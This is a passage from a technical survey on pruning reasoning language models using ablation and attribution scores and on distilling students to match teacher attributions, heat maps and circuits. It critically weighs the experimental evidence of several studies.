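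Some of these differences are probably noise. On Llama, Wanda's GSM8K score rises from 59.5% to 72.1% when it removes twice as many weights, although further pruning is unlikely to restore an ability. On Mistral, both methods score much higher on ARC at 50% than at 20%. If changes of 10 to 20 points can occur by chance, CAP's 12-point lead on GSM8K is weak evidence. Sheth and colleagues used one random seed and reported no margins of error.

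Formatting may account for part of the swings. The test scores only a final line in a prescribed format, so a model that reasons correctly but ends differently gets no credit. Guessing would score about 50% on StrategyQA and 25% on ARC, yet the pruned Llama models scored as low as 6.9% and 8.5%, so they must often have failed to give a valid answer. Sheth and colleagues also suggest formatting as a reason for CAP's deficit on GSM8K at 20%.

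Wanda also did unusually badly here. After it removed half the weights, Llama's perplexity was 55.6, whereas Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues measured 9.86 at the same sparsity. They used the base version of the model and different reference text, but these differences hardly seem enough to explain the gap. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a language model graded written reasoning on competition problems slightly higher after Wanda had removed 20% of the weights than before (2.63 against 2.50). The fall on ARC from 81.1% to 43.9% at the same sparsity is therefore surprising.

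At 50%, CAP raised Llama's perplexity to 428. Sheth and colleagues attribute this to CAP's crude scores for feed-forward blocks, which they say cause it to remove weights that the model needs. They don't report results for pruning by weight size alone. Because CAP multiplies weight size by a factor, comparing it with that baseline, or with a version that shuffles the factors among heads, would show how much the ablation scores contribute.

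### Scoring the answer or the reasoning

Mishra used ablation scores to remove whole heads from four models. Two are ordinary Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The other two have the same sizes and come from the same family, but learned to reason from text written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Mishra replaced each head's output with its average over the reference data, 128 GSM8K problems that the model had solved correctly, and measured the rise in loss on one of three targets:

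- the tokens of the final answer, with the written reasoning still in view
- the tokens of the reasoning
- the tokens of the final answer, with the reasoning deleted

Measuring a head's effect on the final answer can miss heads that help with the reasoning, although the answer is what the user wants. Suppose the reasoning ends with "48 + 24 = 72" and the answer is 72. The model only has to copy the number to predict the answer. A head that helps with addition gets no credit, because the sum is already in the text when Mishra ablates the head.

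In all four models, the loss on the final answer was between 0.00009 and 0.0036, so the model gave the correct tokens a probability of at least 99.6%. Deleting the reasoning lowered this probability to between 19% and 29%. When the reasoning is present, the score is saturated because removing almost any head leaves the answer nearly certain.

To compare the rankings, Mishra removed roughly the number of heads that halves a model's accuracy when heads are ranked using the reasoning tokens. The last column shows how many percentage points lower the accuracy is when heads are ranked using the final answer instead.

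| Model | Share of total importance in the top head, scored on the answer | Heads removed | Cost of scoring the answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5B | 96.9% | 40 of 336 | 27.6 (18.8 to 37.3) |
| Ordinary, 1.5B | 26.0% | 44 of 336 | 32.2 (26.4 to 38.6) |
| Distilled, 7B | 99.6% | 118 of 784 | −1.1 (−18.6 to 21.2) |
| Ordinary, 7B | 59.8% | 118 of 784 | 20.5 (−7.4 to 38.4) |

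For the 1.5B models, Mishra repeated the experiment with five draws of reference problems. Scoring heads on the answer was worse than scoring them on the reasoning every time, and left the models with almost no correct solutions. In the distilled models, the head that dominates the answer scores also ranks first when scored on the reasoning. The answer scores thus identify the most important head but leave the others in nearly arbitrary order, and pruning depends on the order of the lowest-ranked heads.

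But saturation can't be the whole explanation. Ranking heads by the final answer with the reasoning deleted made the 1.5B models lose 27.6 and 35.9 points, at least as many as before, even though that answer is hard to predict and nothing saturates. Neither way of scoring the answer tests whether a head helps write the reasoning. Without the reasoning, the scores measure which heads help the model guess a result it has not worked out.

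Ranking heads by the size of their weights also did very badly, leaving the distilled 1.5B model with 1.2% accuracy after 40 removals. Mishra did not include random removal in this comparison, so it is unclear whether scoring the answer is better than removing heads at random.

Mishra confirmed that neither CAP nor the method of Lucas and colleagues, described below, involves this mistake. CAP measures the loss on the target text that comes with its reference problems, not on an answer that follows the model's own reasoning.

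### The uncertain results at 7 billion parameters

For the larger models, Mishra used only three draws of reference problems, and the results varied too much to support a conclusion. In the distilled 7B model, scoring the reasoning was 22.8 points better in one draw, but 7.2 and 18.8 points worse in the others. The average of −1.1 doesn't show that the target is unimportant at this size, because the interval includes both a large loss and a large gain. Variation between draws is also a reason to be cautious about CAP, whose reported results come from a single random seed.

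Mishra preregistered a prediction that the harm would be greatest in models whose answer scores are concentrated in one head. The rank correlation was −0.80, the opposite of what he predicted, but four models, two of them with very uncertain estimates of harm, are too few to settle the question. Mishra adds that concentration coincides with size in this sample. According to the table, it coincides with distillation instead, since only the two distilled models have one dominant head.

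In a preliminary test, removing only the dominant head lowered accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6% in the distilled 1.5B model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in the 7B model. But of three randomly chosen early heads in the 7B model, one also lowered accuracy by 45 points when removed. Mishra draws no conclusion from this test, partly because a model that can no longer produce readable text would give the same result as one that can no longer reason.

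### From heads to neurons

Mishra then looked for the smallest component whose importance could be measured. The distilled 1.5B model has 250,880 neurons in its feed-forward blocks. Mishra scored single neurons and groups of neurons by their effect on the reasoning tokens, once on each half of the reference data, and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100. The typical effect of a single neuron was 0.000024, about a quarter of the change that rounding errors can produce.

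Mishra also took 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared the effect of removing each whole group with the sum of the effects of removing its neurons one at a time. Removing the group raised the loss in 45 cases, but the separate effects added up to a decrease in all 50, so the two had opposite signs in 90% of the groups. Mishra concludes that the effects of individual neurons cancel.

The sum of the single-neuron effects was typically about ten times as large as the group's effect and had the opposite sign. Cancellation between positive and negative effects can't explain this on its own, because if the effects simply added up, their sum would equal the group's effect. Either the neurons interact strongly, or a small systematic error affects every single-neuron score. An error of −0.00002 per neuron, one fifth of the rounding level, would add up to −0.002 over 100 neurons. This second possibility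 remains open because the single effects are below the level that Mishra could measure. In either case, adding up single-neuron scores is a bad way to predict the effect of removing a group.

Neurons with strong effects behave more simply. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports tests of every subset of 12 selected neurons in three small language models, on questions that chain two facts. The sum of the neurons' individual effects, scaled down by about 20%, accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes groups of seven to nine neurons that are necessary and sufficient for narrow behaviors such as adding a plural -s. The threshold of 100 neurons is therefore not a general limit, and may apply only to broad abilities like mathematical reasoning.

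Interactions also depend on which components researchers remove together. In the name-completion circuit of GPT-2, removing the main and backup heads together does more damage than the sum of their separate effects. But Gong and colleagues found that the damage from removing a random set of 11 heads was approximately the sum of the separate effects.

At least one independent test supports scores for much larger components. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) scored whole weight matrices by their effect on tokens in which distilled models backtrack, express uncertainty, test examples or add knowledge. One matrix in the last layer stood out, and storing only that matrix at a lower precision of 3 bits per weight reduced average accuracy by 16.3%. These scores were also based on reasoning text rather than the final answer.

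### Is there reasoning-specific importance?

A head can be important for mathematics because it does arithmetic or because the model needs it for any text. Mishra tried to separate these cases by taking a component's importance for reasoning and subtracting its importance for comparable text without reasoning. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues similarly subtracted scores to find neurons that produce toxic text.

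For individual heads, subtracting scores on other text from scores on reasoning left mostly noise. The resulting reasoning-specific ranking differed from the ordinary ranking about as much as two reasoning-specific rankings, which Mishra computed on separate halves of the data, differed from each other. This is a common problem with differences. If a head scores 0.50 on reasoning and 0.48 on other text, each with an error of 0.03, the difference of 0.02 is smaller than its error.

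Mishra removed the top 1% of neurons in each ranking. The loss on reasoning tokens rose by 0.70 with the ordinary ranking and by 0.42 with the reasoning-specific one. Removing the top 10% raised it by 1.68 and 1.47, while removing random groups raised it by at most 0.085. Mishra concludes that anyone who wants to preserve reasoning should protect the components important for it, whether or not they are specific to it.

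This is sound advice for pruning, but it doesn't rule out reasoning-specific neurons. Subtraction excludes neurons that matter for both kinds of text, so removing the neurons it selects should do less damage to reasoning. A test of specificity would also measure the damage to other text, which should be small if the neurons are specific. Mishra's comparison includes only the damage to reasoning.

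Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, provide independent evidence from the same two distilled models. They identified heads that were active on math problems only after distillation, heads that were active on them only before it, and heads that were active on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. They then set between five and ten heads of each kind to zero. On problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, the 1.5B model scored 66.2% when intact, 59.0% without the new reasoning heads, 53.0% without the older heads and 0% without the general-knowledge heads. Removing the general-knowledge heads also reduced its scores on the other three tests to zero, so these heads are probably necessary for producing any coherent text. The 7B model scored 81.9% when intact and between 78.3% and 83.1% after each kind of head was removed. In the smaller model at least, the heads most necessary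 for mathematics were not the ones that appeared during distillation.

### Why perplexity and accuracy can both mislead

When researchers measure perplexity, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens. In use, it predicts from its own output, so one mistake can lead to others. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens and any wrong token ruins it. Raising the chance of an error from 0.1% to 1% per token cuts the share of solutions that succeed from 82% to 13%, but raises the average loss per token by only 0.009.

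After CAP and Wanda each removed 20% of Llama's weights, the model pruned with CAP had worse perplexity on Wikipedia text (9.57 against 8.70) but scored 27 points higher on ARC. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) compares seven algorithms for removing whole layers. When the algorithms chose layers by their effect on a task, those that produced models with worse perplexity tended to produce better accuracy, with a median correlation of 0.55, although seven is a small sample.

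Mishra's own evidence is mixed. In the ordinary 7B model, scoring the answer lowered accuracy by 20.5 points on average, but the loss on reasoning tokens was 0.35 lower than with the better ranking. The accuracy figure is uncertain, though. In the distilled 1.5B model, where the drop in accuracy is well established, the loss rose by 3.18, making perplexity 24 times higher. Mishra's summary that perplexity barely changes does not fit this model, where either accuracy or perplexity would have revealed the damage.

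Accuracy can also give a wrong impression of what a pruned model has lost. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied distilled models after SparseGPT had removed individual weights. They tested problems from MATH-500, a set of harder math problems, that the intact 7B model had solved. When they increased sparsity from 50% to 60%, the share of solutions that ended with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%, while the share that never ended rose from 3.8% to 16.8%. At 60% sparsity, 41% of the solutions that never ended contained the correct answer, typically after about an eighth of the text, but the model kept checking and repeating itself until it reached the length limit.

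Something similar may have affected Mishra's results, because Mishra stopped each solution after 1,024 tokens. The 1.5B models pruned by answer scores gave a recognizable answer in only 56% to 64% of cases, compared with more than 97% for those pruned by reasoning scores. Some of the loss in accuracy may therefore come from unfinished solutions rather than errors in reasoning.

*Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) reports a pruned model that lost only 1.9 points of accuracy on GSM8K but generated about twice as many tokens per problem (799 instead of 386). Engineers prune these models to make them cheaper to run, so the extra tokens may cancel the savings.

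### Reconstructing the model's own reasoning

In *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025) prune reasoning models with SparseGPT, which is designed to preserve each layer's outputs on a reference text. They don't measure how removing a head affects the answer, and their only change to SparseGPT is the reference text. This text usually consists of web pages or problem statements, but a reasoning model spends most of its time processing text it has written itself. Lucas and colleagues therefore have the unpruned model solve the reference problems and include up to 8,192 tokens of its output for each.

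The table shows results on MATH-500 for distilled models with half of their weights removed. All versions used a million tokens of reference text.

| Reference text | Accuracy, 1.5B | Accuracy, 7B | Minutes to complete the test, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 83.2% | 93.6% | 23.3 |
| Web pages | 35.6% | 74.4% | 135.0 |
| Problem statements | 49.6% | 81.2% | 115.6 |
| Problem statements and the model's own reasoning | 66.4% | 90.0% | 35.3 |

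The 7B model took almost six times as long after pruning with web pages as reference text, because it wrote much longer solutions. Including the model's own reasoning in the reference text removed most of this delay and most of the loss in accuracy. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the 7B model scored 37.4% when intact, 9.9% after pruning with web text and 28.3% after pruning with its own reasoning.

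To see where the improvement arises, Lucas and colleagues compared the last layer's activations in the pruned and intact models, token by token, on new problems. The version pruned with problem statements alone matched the intact model slightly more closely on the problem statement, but the version pruned with reasoning matched it more closely throughout the solution, which is far longer.

The reasoning can come from a different model. When Lucas and colleagues pruned the 7B model with solutions written by a 14B model, accuracy at 50% sparsity was 87.6%, compared with 90.0% when they used the 7B model's own solutions. This difference is not much larger than the margin of error. At 40% sparsity, the larger model's solutions gave slightly higher accuracy.

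Both this method and Mishra's experiments support judging components on reasoning text. As with Wanda, however, the scores contain no information about the model's answer, so their success is not evidence that they identify the parts responsible for the reasoning. How this method compares with CAP is unknown, because Sheth and colleagues tested CAP on different models and compared it only with Wanda.

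The benefit of self-written reasoning also varies between studies. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (*OBC-Prune*, 2026) repeated the experiment on the distilled 1.5B model and measured 52.8% at 50% sparsity, compared with the original 66.4%. When they used Wanda instead of SparseGPT to remove 40% of the 7B model's weights, self-written reasoning gave 63.4% and web pages gave 70.2%. They suspect that using self-written reasoning preserves the weights behind wrong solutions as readily as those behind correct ones.

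Their remedy again uses ablation, but on sentences of the reference text instead of heads. For each problem, they take one correct and one incorrect solution by the model. They hide one sentence at a time from everything that follows and measure how much the model's later predictions change. They then give influential sentences more weight in the reference data if they come from correct solutions and less if they come from incorrect ones. With this method, the 7B model pruned by Wanda scored 86.2%, close to its 88.6% before pruning.

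The sentence scores may contribute little to this result. *OBC-Prune* sets the weight of a token in a correct solution to 1 plus twice its sentence's share of the total influence, and the shares add up to 1. In a solution with 100 sentences, the average share is 0.01 and the average weight is 1.02. Unless a few sentences account for most of the influence, the weighting barely changes the reference data. Nguyen and colleagues also found that accuracy was stable when they varied the strength of the weighting. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from how they select the reference text. They include only problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and use a correct solution of medium length for each.

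## Training students to match a teacher's attributions

Pruning uses attribution scores to choose which of a network's components to keep. A student model has its own weights, so the teacher's scores can influence it only through training. The usual method adds a loss term that penalizes differences between the student's attributions and the teacher's.

### The distillation loss

A classifier computes a raw score z for every class and converts these scores to probabilities. In distillation, engineers first divide the scores by a number τ, the temperature:

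p(j) = exp(zⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/τ)

A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. If the teacher's raw scores for corgi, fox and truck are 6, 3 and 0, the probabilities are 95%, 4.7% and 0.2% at a temperature of 1, but 59%, 28% and 13% at a temperature of 4. The less likely answers then have more influence on the student, whose loss is

L_KD = τ² × Σⱼ p_T(j) × log(p_T(j) / p_S(j))

with T for the teacher and S for the student. The loss is zero when all the probabilities match. The factor τ² keeps the training signal from shrinking as the temperature rises.

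A student with zero loss on every possible input would compute the same function as its teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that students usually fall far short of this. They trained a ResNet-50 to copy another ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so the student could in principle have matched the teacher exactly. The teacher was right on 74.8% of the test images and the student on 75.3%, but they gave the same answer on only 85.5%.

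The student had the same architecture as the teacher, so it did not lack capacity. More varied training images helped little. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, the best of several ways to vary the images gave 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for the standard way. The main problem was the training itself, because students often failed to match the teacher even on the images used for distillation. A ResNet-20 student agreed with a ResNet-20 teacher on 79% of those images after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. Training could find the teacher's function only if the student started close enough to it. When Stanton and colleagues started the student from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights, agreement came close to 100% if the teacher's share was at least 37.5%, but not if it was 25%.

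Agreement also rises with accuracy, whether or not one model has learned from the other. Two independently trained models that are right on 75% and 95% of inputs must agree on at least 70% of them. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained other students on unrelated teachers, and in many cases these students agreed with the original teacher nearly as often as its own student did. High agreement is thus weak evidence that a student has learned anything particular to its teacher.

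A student's agreement with its teacher is also only loosely related to its performance. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students that agreed more with their teachers gained more from distillation on small datasets, although agreement never reached 100%. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between agreement and performance.

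### Attention transfer

Researchers were training students on more than the teacher's answers before these findings. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, trained students to match maps of where the teacher's activations are large. They summed the squared activations of all filters at each position in a layer. They then scaled each map to length 1 and penalized the distance between the student's map and the teacher's, usually in several layers at once.

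Matching the maps of a ResNet-34 teacher lowered a ResNet-18's error on ImageNet from 30.4% to 29.3%. On CIFAR-10, a small network's error fell from 8.77% to 7.93% when it matched the maps, but only to 8.51% when it matched the full activations, which contain much more information. Ordinary distillation reduced the error further, to 7.41%.

These maps depend only on the size of activations, so they are the same whichever class one wants to explain and are not attributions of an answer. Zagoruyko and Komodakis also trained the student to match the gradient of the teacher's error with respect to each pixel, which is closer to attribution. They compared this method with two penalties that involve no teacher. One discourages large gradients, and the other requires the gradient map to flip when the image is flipped. The table shows errors on CIFAR-10 from single training runs.

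| Added to the student's training | Error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5% |
| Penalty on large gradients, no teacher | 12.5% |
| Match the teacher's gradients | 12.1% |
| Ordinary distillation | 12.1% |
| Penalty on gradients that do not flip with the image, no teacher | 11.8% |
| Match the teacher's activation maps | 11.2% |

Most of the benefit of matching gradients also appeared without a teacher, so it may have come from smoother gradients rather than from knowledge of what the teacher used. One run is not enough to settle this, but few later studies of attribution matching include a comparison without a teacher.

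### Matching heat maps

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues call their method explanation-enhanced distillation, or e²KD. It compares heat maps, which are grids of attribution scores over an image. For most networks they use Grad-CAM, which combines the maps of all the filters in the last convolutional layer. The weight w of each filter is the average gradient of the chosen class's score over that filter's positions, and the value at position p is

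map(p) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ × activation of filter k at p)

If two filters have weights of 2 and −1, the Grad-CAM map has the value 5 where their activations are 3 and 1. Where the activations are 1 and 4, the weighted sum is −2, so Grad-CAM sets the value to 0. In a ResNet, only averaging and one linear layer follow the last convolution, so the map is gradient times activation summed over the filters, apart from a constant factor and with negative values set to 0. On ImageNet the map has 7 × 7 cells, and each corresponds to a patch of 32 × 32 pixels. The map shows where the evidence is in the last layer, but not how earlier layers produced it.

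Both models explain the class that the teacher predicts, and the student minimizes

L = L_KD + λ × (1 − cosine similarity of the two maps)

The cosine similarity compares the pattern of two maps and ignores their overall size. Maps with the values (3, 1, 0, 0) and (6, 2, 0, 0) have a similarity of 1, so the added term is zero. For (3, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 3, 0, 0) the similarity is 0.6 and the term is 0.4.

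The main experiment distills a ResNet-34 with 73.3% accuracy into a ResNet-18. Each cell gives accuracy and agreement with the teacher, both in percent, on the full ImageNet test set.

| Training of the student | 50 images per class | 200 images per class | All training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels only | 23.3, 24.8 | 47.0, 50.2 | 69.8, 76.8 |
| Labels and attention transfer | 38.3, 41.1 | 54.7, 59.0 | 69.7, 74.9 |
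| Ordinary distillation | 49.8, 55.5 | 63.1, 71.9 | 71.8, 81.2 |
| Distillation and heat maps (e²KD) | 54.9, 61.7 | 64.1, 73.2 | 71.8, 81.6 |

Heat maps help most when images are scarce. With all the data, they leave accuracy unchanged and raise agreement by 0.4 points.

Higher accuracy can account for the larger rise in agreement with 50 images per class, without better copying of the teacher. Agreement rises by 1.23 points for every point of accuracy when ordinary distillation uses 200 images per class instead of 50, and by 1.22 when heat maps are added at 50 images. A student that became equally accurate through more data would therefore agree with the teacher about as often. Stanton and colleagues trained students on an unrelated teacher's answers. Doing the same with heat maps would show how much of the gain is specific to this teacher.

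Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found gains with B-cos networks as well as with Grad-CAM. In a B-cos network, the output for each image is an exact weighted sum of the input, so the weights can serve as the explanation. With 50 images per class, the student's accuracy rose from 35.3% to 43.9%. Heat maps also helped when the training images were unrelated to the task. A student that learned from an ImageNet teacher's responses to photographs of scenes reached 19.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 14.9% without the maps.

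### Birds on the wrong background

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used the Waterbirds-100 dataset to test whether a student uses the same features as its teacher. In the training images, every waterbird appears over water and every landbird over land, so a student can learn the correct answers from the background alone. In earlier work, the researchers had trained the teacher, a ResNet-50, so that its explanations focused on the bird.

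On test images with the backgrounds reversed, students from four families of network had accuracies of 20.5% to 27.5% after ordinary distillation and 32.2% to 37.8% with heat maps. Guessing would score 50%, so even the students trained with heat maps followed the background more often than the bird. Heat maps also raised agreement with the teacher, from 55.5–59.0% to 64.4–68.7%. The teacher's own accuracy was 99.0% on matching backgrounds and 61.2% on reversed ones.

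With only two classes, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their accuracy and agreement determine how often both are right. The reported figures imply that the ConvNeXt student and its teacher were both right on 18.6% of the images when the student was trained without heat maps, and on 28.9% when it was trained with them. About 10 points of the student's 11.7-point gain in accuracy therefore came from images that the teacher also gets right. A student that had learned from its teacher to use the bird would show this pattern, but images with a large, clear bird are probably easier for every model.

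Heat maps contain information here that the teacher's answers lack, because the bird and the background always match the same answer during training. But the student only needed to learn where the bird was. The researchers had used human annotations to direct the teacher's explanations during its training, and the heat maps included this guidance. A plain outline of the bird might have helped the student as much or more.

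Model selection also somewhat favored heat maps. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tried eight training settings with heat maps but two without, and chose among settings by accuracy on validation images that included reversed backgrounds. The extra settings are unlikely to account for a gain of 10 points or more in all four students, but they may have added to it.

### Copying the style of an explanation

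A student can also inherit properties of the teacher's explanations. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used two teachers for PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the objects. One teacher had learned to keep the positive values of its explanation maps inside the boxes, and the other to make the highlighted area match the boxes. The table shows how well the maps meet each of these aims, in percent, along with F1, which measures how well the model identifies the objects in an image.

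| Teacher and student | Share of positive values inside the box | Overlap with the box | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First teacher | 75.7 | 21.3 | 72.5 |
| Its student, ordinary distillation | 60.1 | 31.6 | 60.1 |
| Its student, with maps | 71.1 | 24.8 | 67.6 |
| Second teacher | 65.0 | 49.7 | 72.8 |
| Its student, ordinary distillation | 58.9 | 35.7 | 62.7 |
| Its student, with maps | 60.3 | 45.7 | 64.8 |

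Each student moved towards its own teacher on both measures, even when this worsened its score. The first teacher's maps overlap poorly with the boxes, and its student's overlap fell from 31.6% to 24.8%. If the maps had given the student only a general hint about objects, its overlap would have risen. The students therefore learned something specific to their teacher's explanations. This is weaker evidence about the teacher's computation, because the students were trained to match the maps, and training on any learnable target would have affected them.

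In one experiment, a vision transformer (the student) learned to match the explanation maps of a convolutional network (the teacher). The student divides an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so its explanations normally change when the image shifts by a few pixels and recover when the shift reaches 16. The teacher's explanations recover every four pixels. After the student trained on the teacher's maps, its explanations also recovered every four pixels, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 64.8% to 66.3%.

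Parchami-Araghi and colleagues then computed the teacher's map only once for each image and cropped or flipped it together with the image during training. These "frozen" maps save computation but are only approximate, because the teacher would produce a somewhat different map for each crop. Unlike maps recomputed by the teacher, they move exactly with the image. A transformer trained on them learned this property, and its explanations were almost unaffected by shifts and more stable than the teacher's.

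Frozen maps also improved accuracy. With a B-cos DenseNet-169 teacher and 50 images per class, ordinary maps raised the student's accuracy from 37.3% to 45.4%. When the teacher's answers and maps were both frozen, the maps raised it from 33.4% to 38.7%. The maps therefore keep much of their benefit even when they no longer describe exactly what the teacher does with the current image.

### Matching scores for words

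For text, the student can match the teacher's score for each token. In *AD-KD*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) distilled a BERT model with 110 million parameters into one with 66 million. Every token enters BERT as 768 numbers, and the researchers computed an integrated gradients score for each number, with a meaningless padding token as the baseline. For the teacher, they kept only the largest scores. They combined each token's scores into one value by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root, so that positive and negative scores did not cancel. They scaled the vector of values for the whole text to length 1 and penalized the distance between the student's vector and the teacher's. They did this for every possible answer, not just the teacher's top prediction.

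On the development data of GLUE, a set of language tasks, the student averaged 83.4, compared with 81.6 for ordinary distillation and 84.1 for the teacher. On the official test data, the student averaged 79.6, compared with 78.6 for ordinary distillation and 81.4 for the teacher. The smaller gain on the test data is the safer estimate, since Wu and colleagues searched over more settings than ordinary distillation has. Some of the development sets are also small. The 4.1-point gain on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, amounts to about 11 of 276 examples.

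The student scored 58.3 on judging whether sentences are grammatical when trained with both the attributions and the teacher's probabilities. It scored 53.6 when trained without the attributions and 53.9 without the probabilities, so each helped even when the other was present. Attributions to the input worked better than attributions to deeper layers. On film reviews, the gain nearly vanished or reversed. Wu and colleagues suggest that in such short texts the student can already infer the important words from the teacher's answers.

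The most revealing ablation varies how accurately the attributions are computed. To save time, the main experiments measure the gradient only at the actual input instead of averaging it along the path. This gives a linear estimate, and integrated gradients was designed to correct the failures of such estimates. When Wu and colleagues used more points, up to eight, performance fluctuated without steadily improving. A better approximation should have helped if students learned more from more faithful attributions. Rough scores may be enough to identify the words the student should use.

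The method needs access to the teacher's gradients and makes training 1.2 to 3 times slower. When the gradients are unavailable, Wu and colleagues propose scoring words by removing them, or using the teacher's written reasoning instead.

### Teachers with built-in explanations

In *Improving Knowledge Distillation with Teacher's Explanation*, Chowdhury, Liang and colleagues (2023) avoid the question of faithfulness by building the explanation into the teacher. They divide the input features into groups and give each group its own small network, which outputs a probability for every class. The teacher adds the logarithms of these probabilities, corrects for how common each class is, and converts the result into its answer. Each group's contribution is therefore known exactly. The student has the same structure on a smaller scale and learns to match both the contributions and the answer.

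On CIFAR-100, a small VGG network reached 68.7% accuracy when trained alone and 70.4% with ordinary distillation. A student of similar size trained with this method reached 73.5%, but its structure differs from the VGG network's, so the explanations may not account for all of the gain.

A student can learn to match a fixed teacher's attributions because it sees the whole input, which determines every score. The results of e²KD and AD-KD confirm this. Chowdhury and colleagues argue that ordinary attributions are unsuitable for teaching because the same feature value can receive different scores in different inputs, so there is no function from features to scores for the student to learn. That is true only of functions that see one feature at a time.

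### Do students need anything more than a location?

Very coarse maps can also be useful. *Class Attention Transfer Based Knowledge Distillation* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2023) uses class activation maps, which resemble Grad-CAM maps but keep negative values. Each class has its own map, whose average is the class's score. The method, CAT-KD, shrinks each map to 2 × 2 cells, scales it to length 1 and trains the student to match the teacher's maps for all classes.

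Guo and colleagues trained some students on maps alone, without labels or scores, to isolate the effect of the maps. On CIFAR-100, a small ShuffleNet reached 76.2% accuracy with maps from a ResNet-50, compared with 70.5% when trained on labels. A small ResNet reached 72.5% with 2 × 2 maps but only 67.9% with the original 8 × 8 maps. For two other students, replacing each map value with 1 if it was above average and 0 otherwise lowered accuracy by less than one point. Guo and colleagues conclude that the location of a map's high values matters, rather than the exact values.

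However, their maps contain more than location. Scaling removes a map's magnitude but keeps its signs. If the correct class has the map (5, 4, 6, 5) and a wrong class has (−2, −1, −3, −2), their averages after scaling are about 0.5 and −0.5. A student that matches both maps can tell the classes apart without any label. The experiment with binary maps does not rule this out, because if the threshold was the average over all classes, the correct class's map would be mostly ones and the others mostly zeros.

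Two further results fit this explanation. Students that had seen images of only some classes could recognize images of the others, which they could hardly have learned from the positions of objects. When Guo and colleagues trained students on Grad-CAM maps of all classes on CIFAR-10, accuracy was only 10% to 15%, compared with 10% for guessing. They attribute this to Grad-CAM's maps for wrong classes containing little useful information. In networks of this type, Grad-CAM's maps differ from CAT-KD's mainly because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so the loss of those values would explain the low accuracy. Training on CAT-KD's maps is therefore partly another way of distilling the teacher's answers.

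The map in e²KD is a purer location hint, because it covers a single class and has no negative values. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues changed CAT-KD into e²KD step by step, using ImageNet with 50 images per class. CAT-KD reached 32.2% accuracy, and using 7 × 7 maps with an adjusted weight for the map term raised this to 35.0%. Replacing the label loss with ordinary distillation and keeping only the map for the predicted class raised it to 53.1%. Switching to Grad-CAM then made almost no difference (52.9%). Higher resolution helped slightly, but most of the gap between the two methods comes from learning the teacher's probabilities.

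*Model compression using knowledge distillation with integrated gradients* (Hernandez, Chang and Nordling, 2025) blends the teacher's attribution maps into some of the training images, which brightens the important pixels. The maps can only draw the student's attention to a region, because the student produces no maps of its own and the loss doesn't require it to use the region in the same way as the teacher. The student reached 92.6% on CIFAR-10, against 91.5% for one trained without distillation.

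Simple control experiments could distinguish these possibilities. If maps taken from other images also help, the gain comes from a general effect on training, like that of the penalties used without a teacher, or from the tendency of objects to be near the center. If outlines of the objects work equally well, the object's location is enough to produce the gain. If the maps of an independently trained network work equally well, they contain information about the images but nothing specific to the teacher. The published experiments on e²KD, CAT-KD and AD-KD include neither random nor shuffled maps.

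Wu and colleagues ran something close to a test of maps for the wrong class. They used MNLI, where the possible answers are that one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and trained each student on the attributions for a single answer throughout. That answer was wrong for most examples, but all three versions beat ordinary distillation. The student's attributions were still matched to the teacher's for the same answer, so they gave the student information about the teacher. A stricter control would match the student's attributions for one answer to the teacher's for another. Researchers can also compare students trained on maps from different attribution methods, as *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) does for translation.

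### Matching circuits instead of maps

A student can match its teacher's maps perfectly and still compute its answers differently. Suppose a teacher recognizes a waterbird by its beak and a student recognizes it by its color. Both networks have strong activations on the bird, so their maps could be identical on a grid of 7 × 7 cells. But the two models would disagree about a bird with the right beak and an unusual color. The Waterbirds results show that training on maps changes what the student relies on, but only in terms of the bird versus the background.

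Students trained only on a teacher's answers reorganize its computation. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared how GPT-2 and its distilled version, DistilGPT2, continue sequences of numbers. GPT-2 has an attention head that detects repeated elements, but they found no counterpart in DistilGPT2. The student also combined several functions in single components and depended more heavily on the few components that remained. They saw similar changes in distilled versions of BERT and Llama.

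*Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) therefore trains the student to match the teacher's components directly. The teacher is a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the student has 3 billion. The two tasks are tracking which object is in which box and inferring what a character in a story believes. The method first identifies the attention heads that matter for the task, then pairs each student head with the teacher head whose ablation has the most similar effect.

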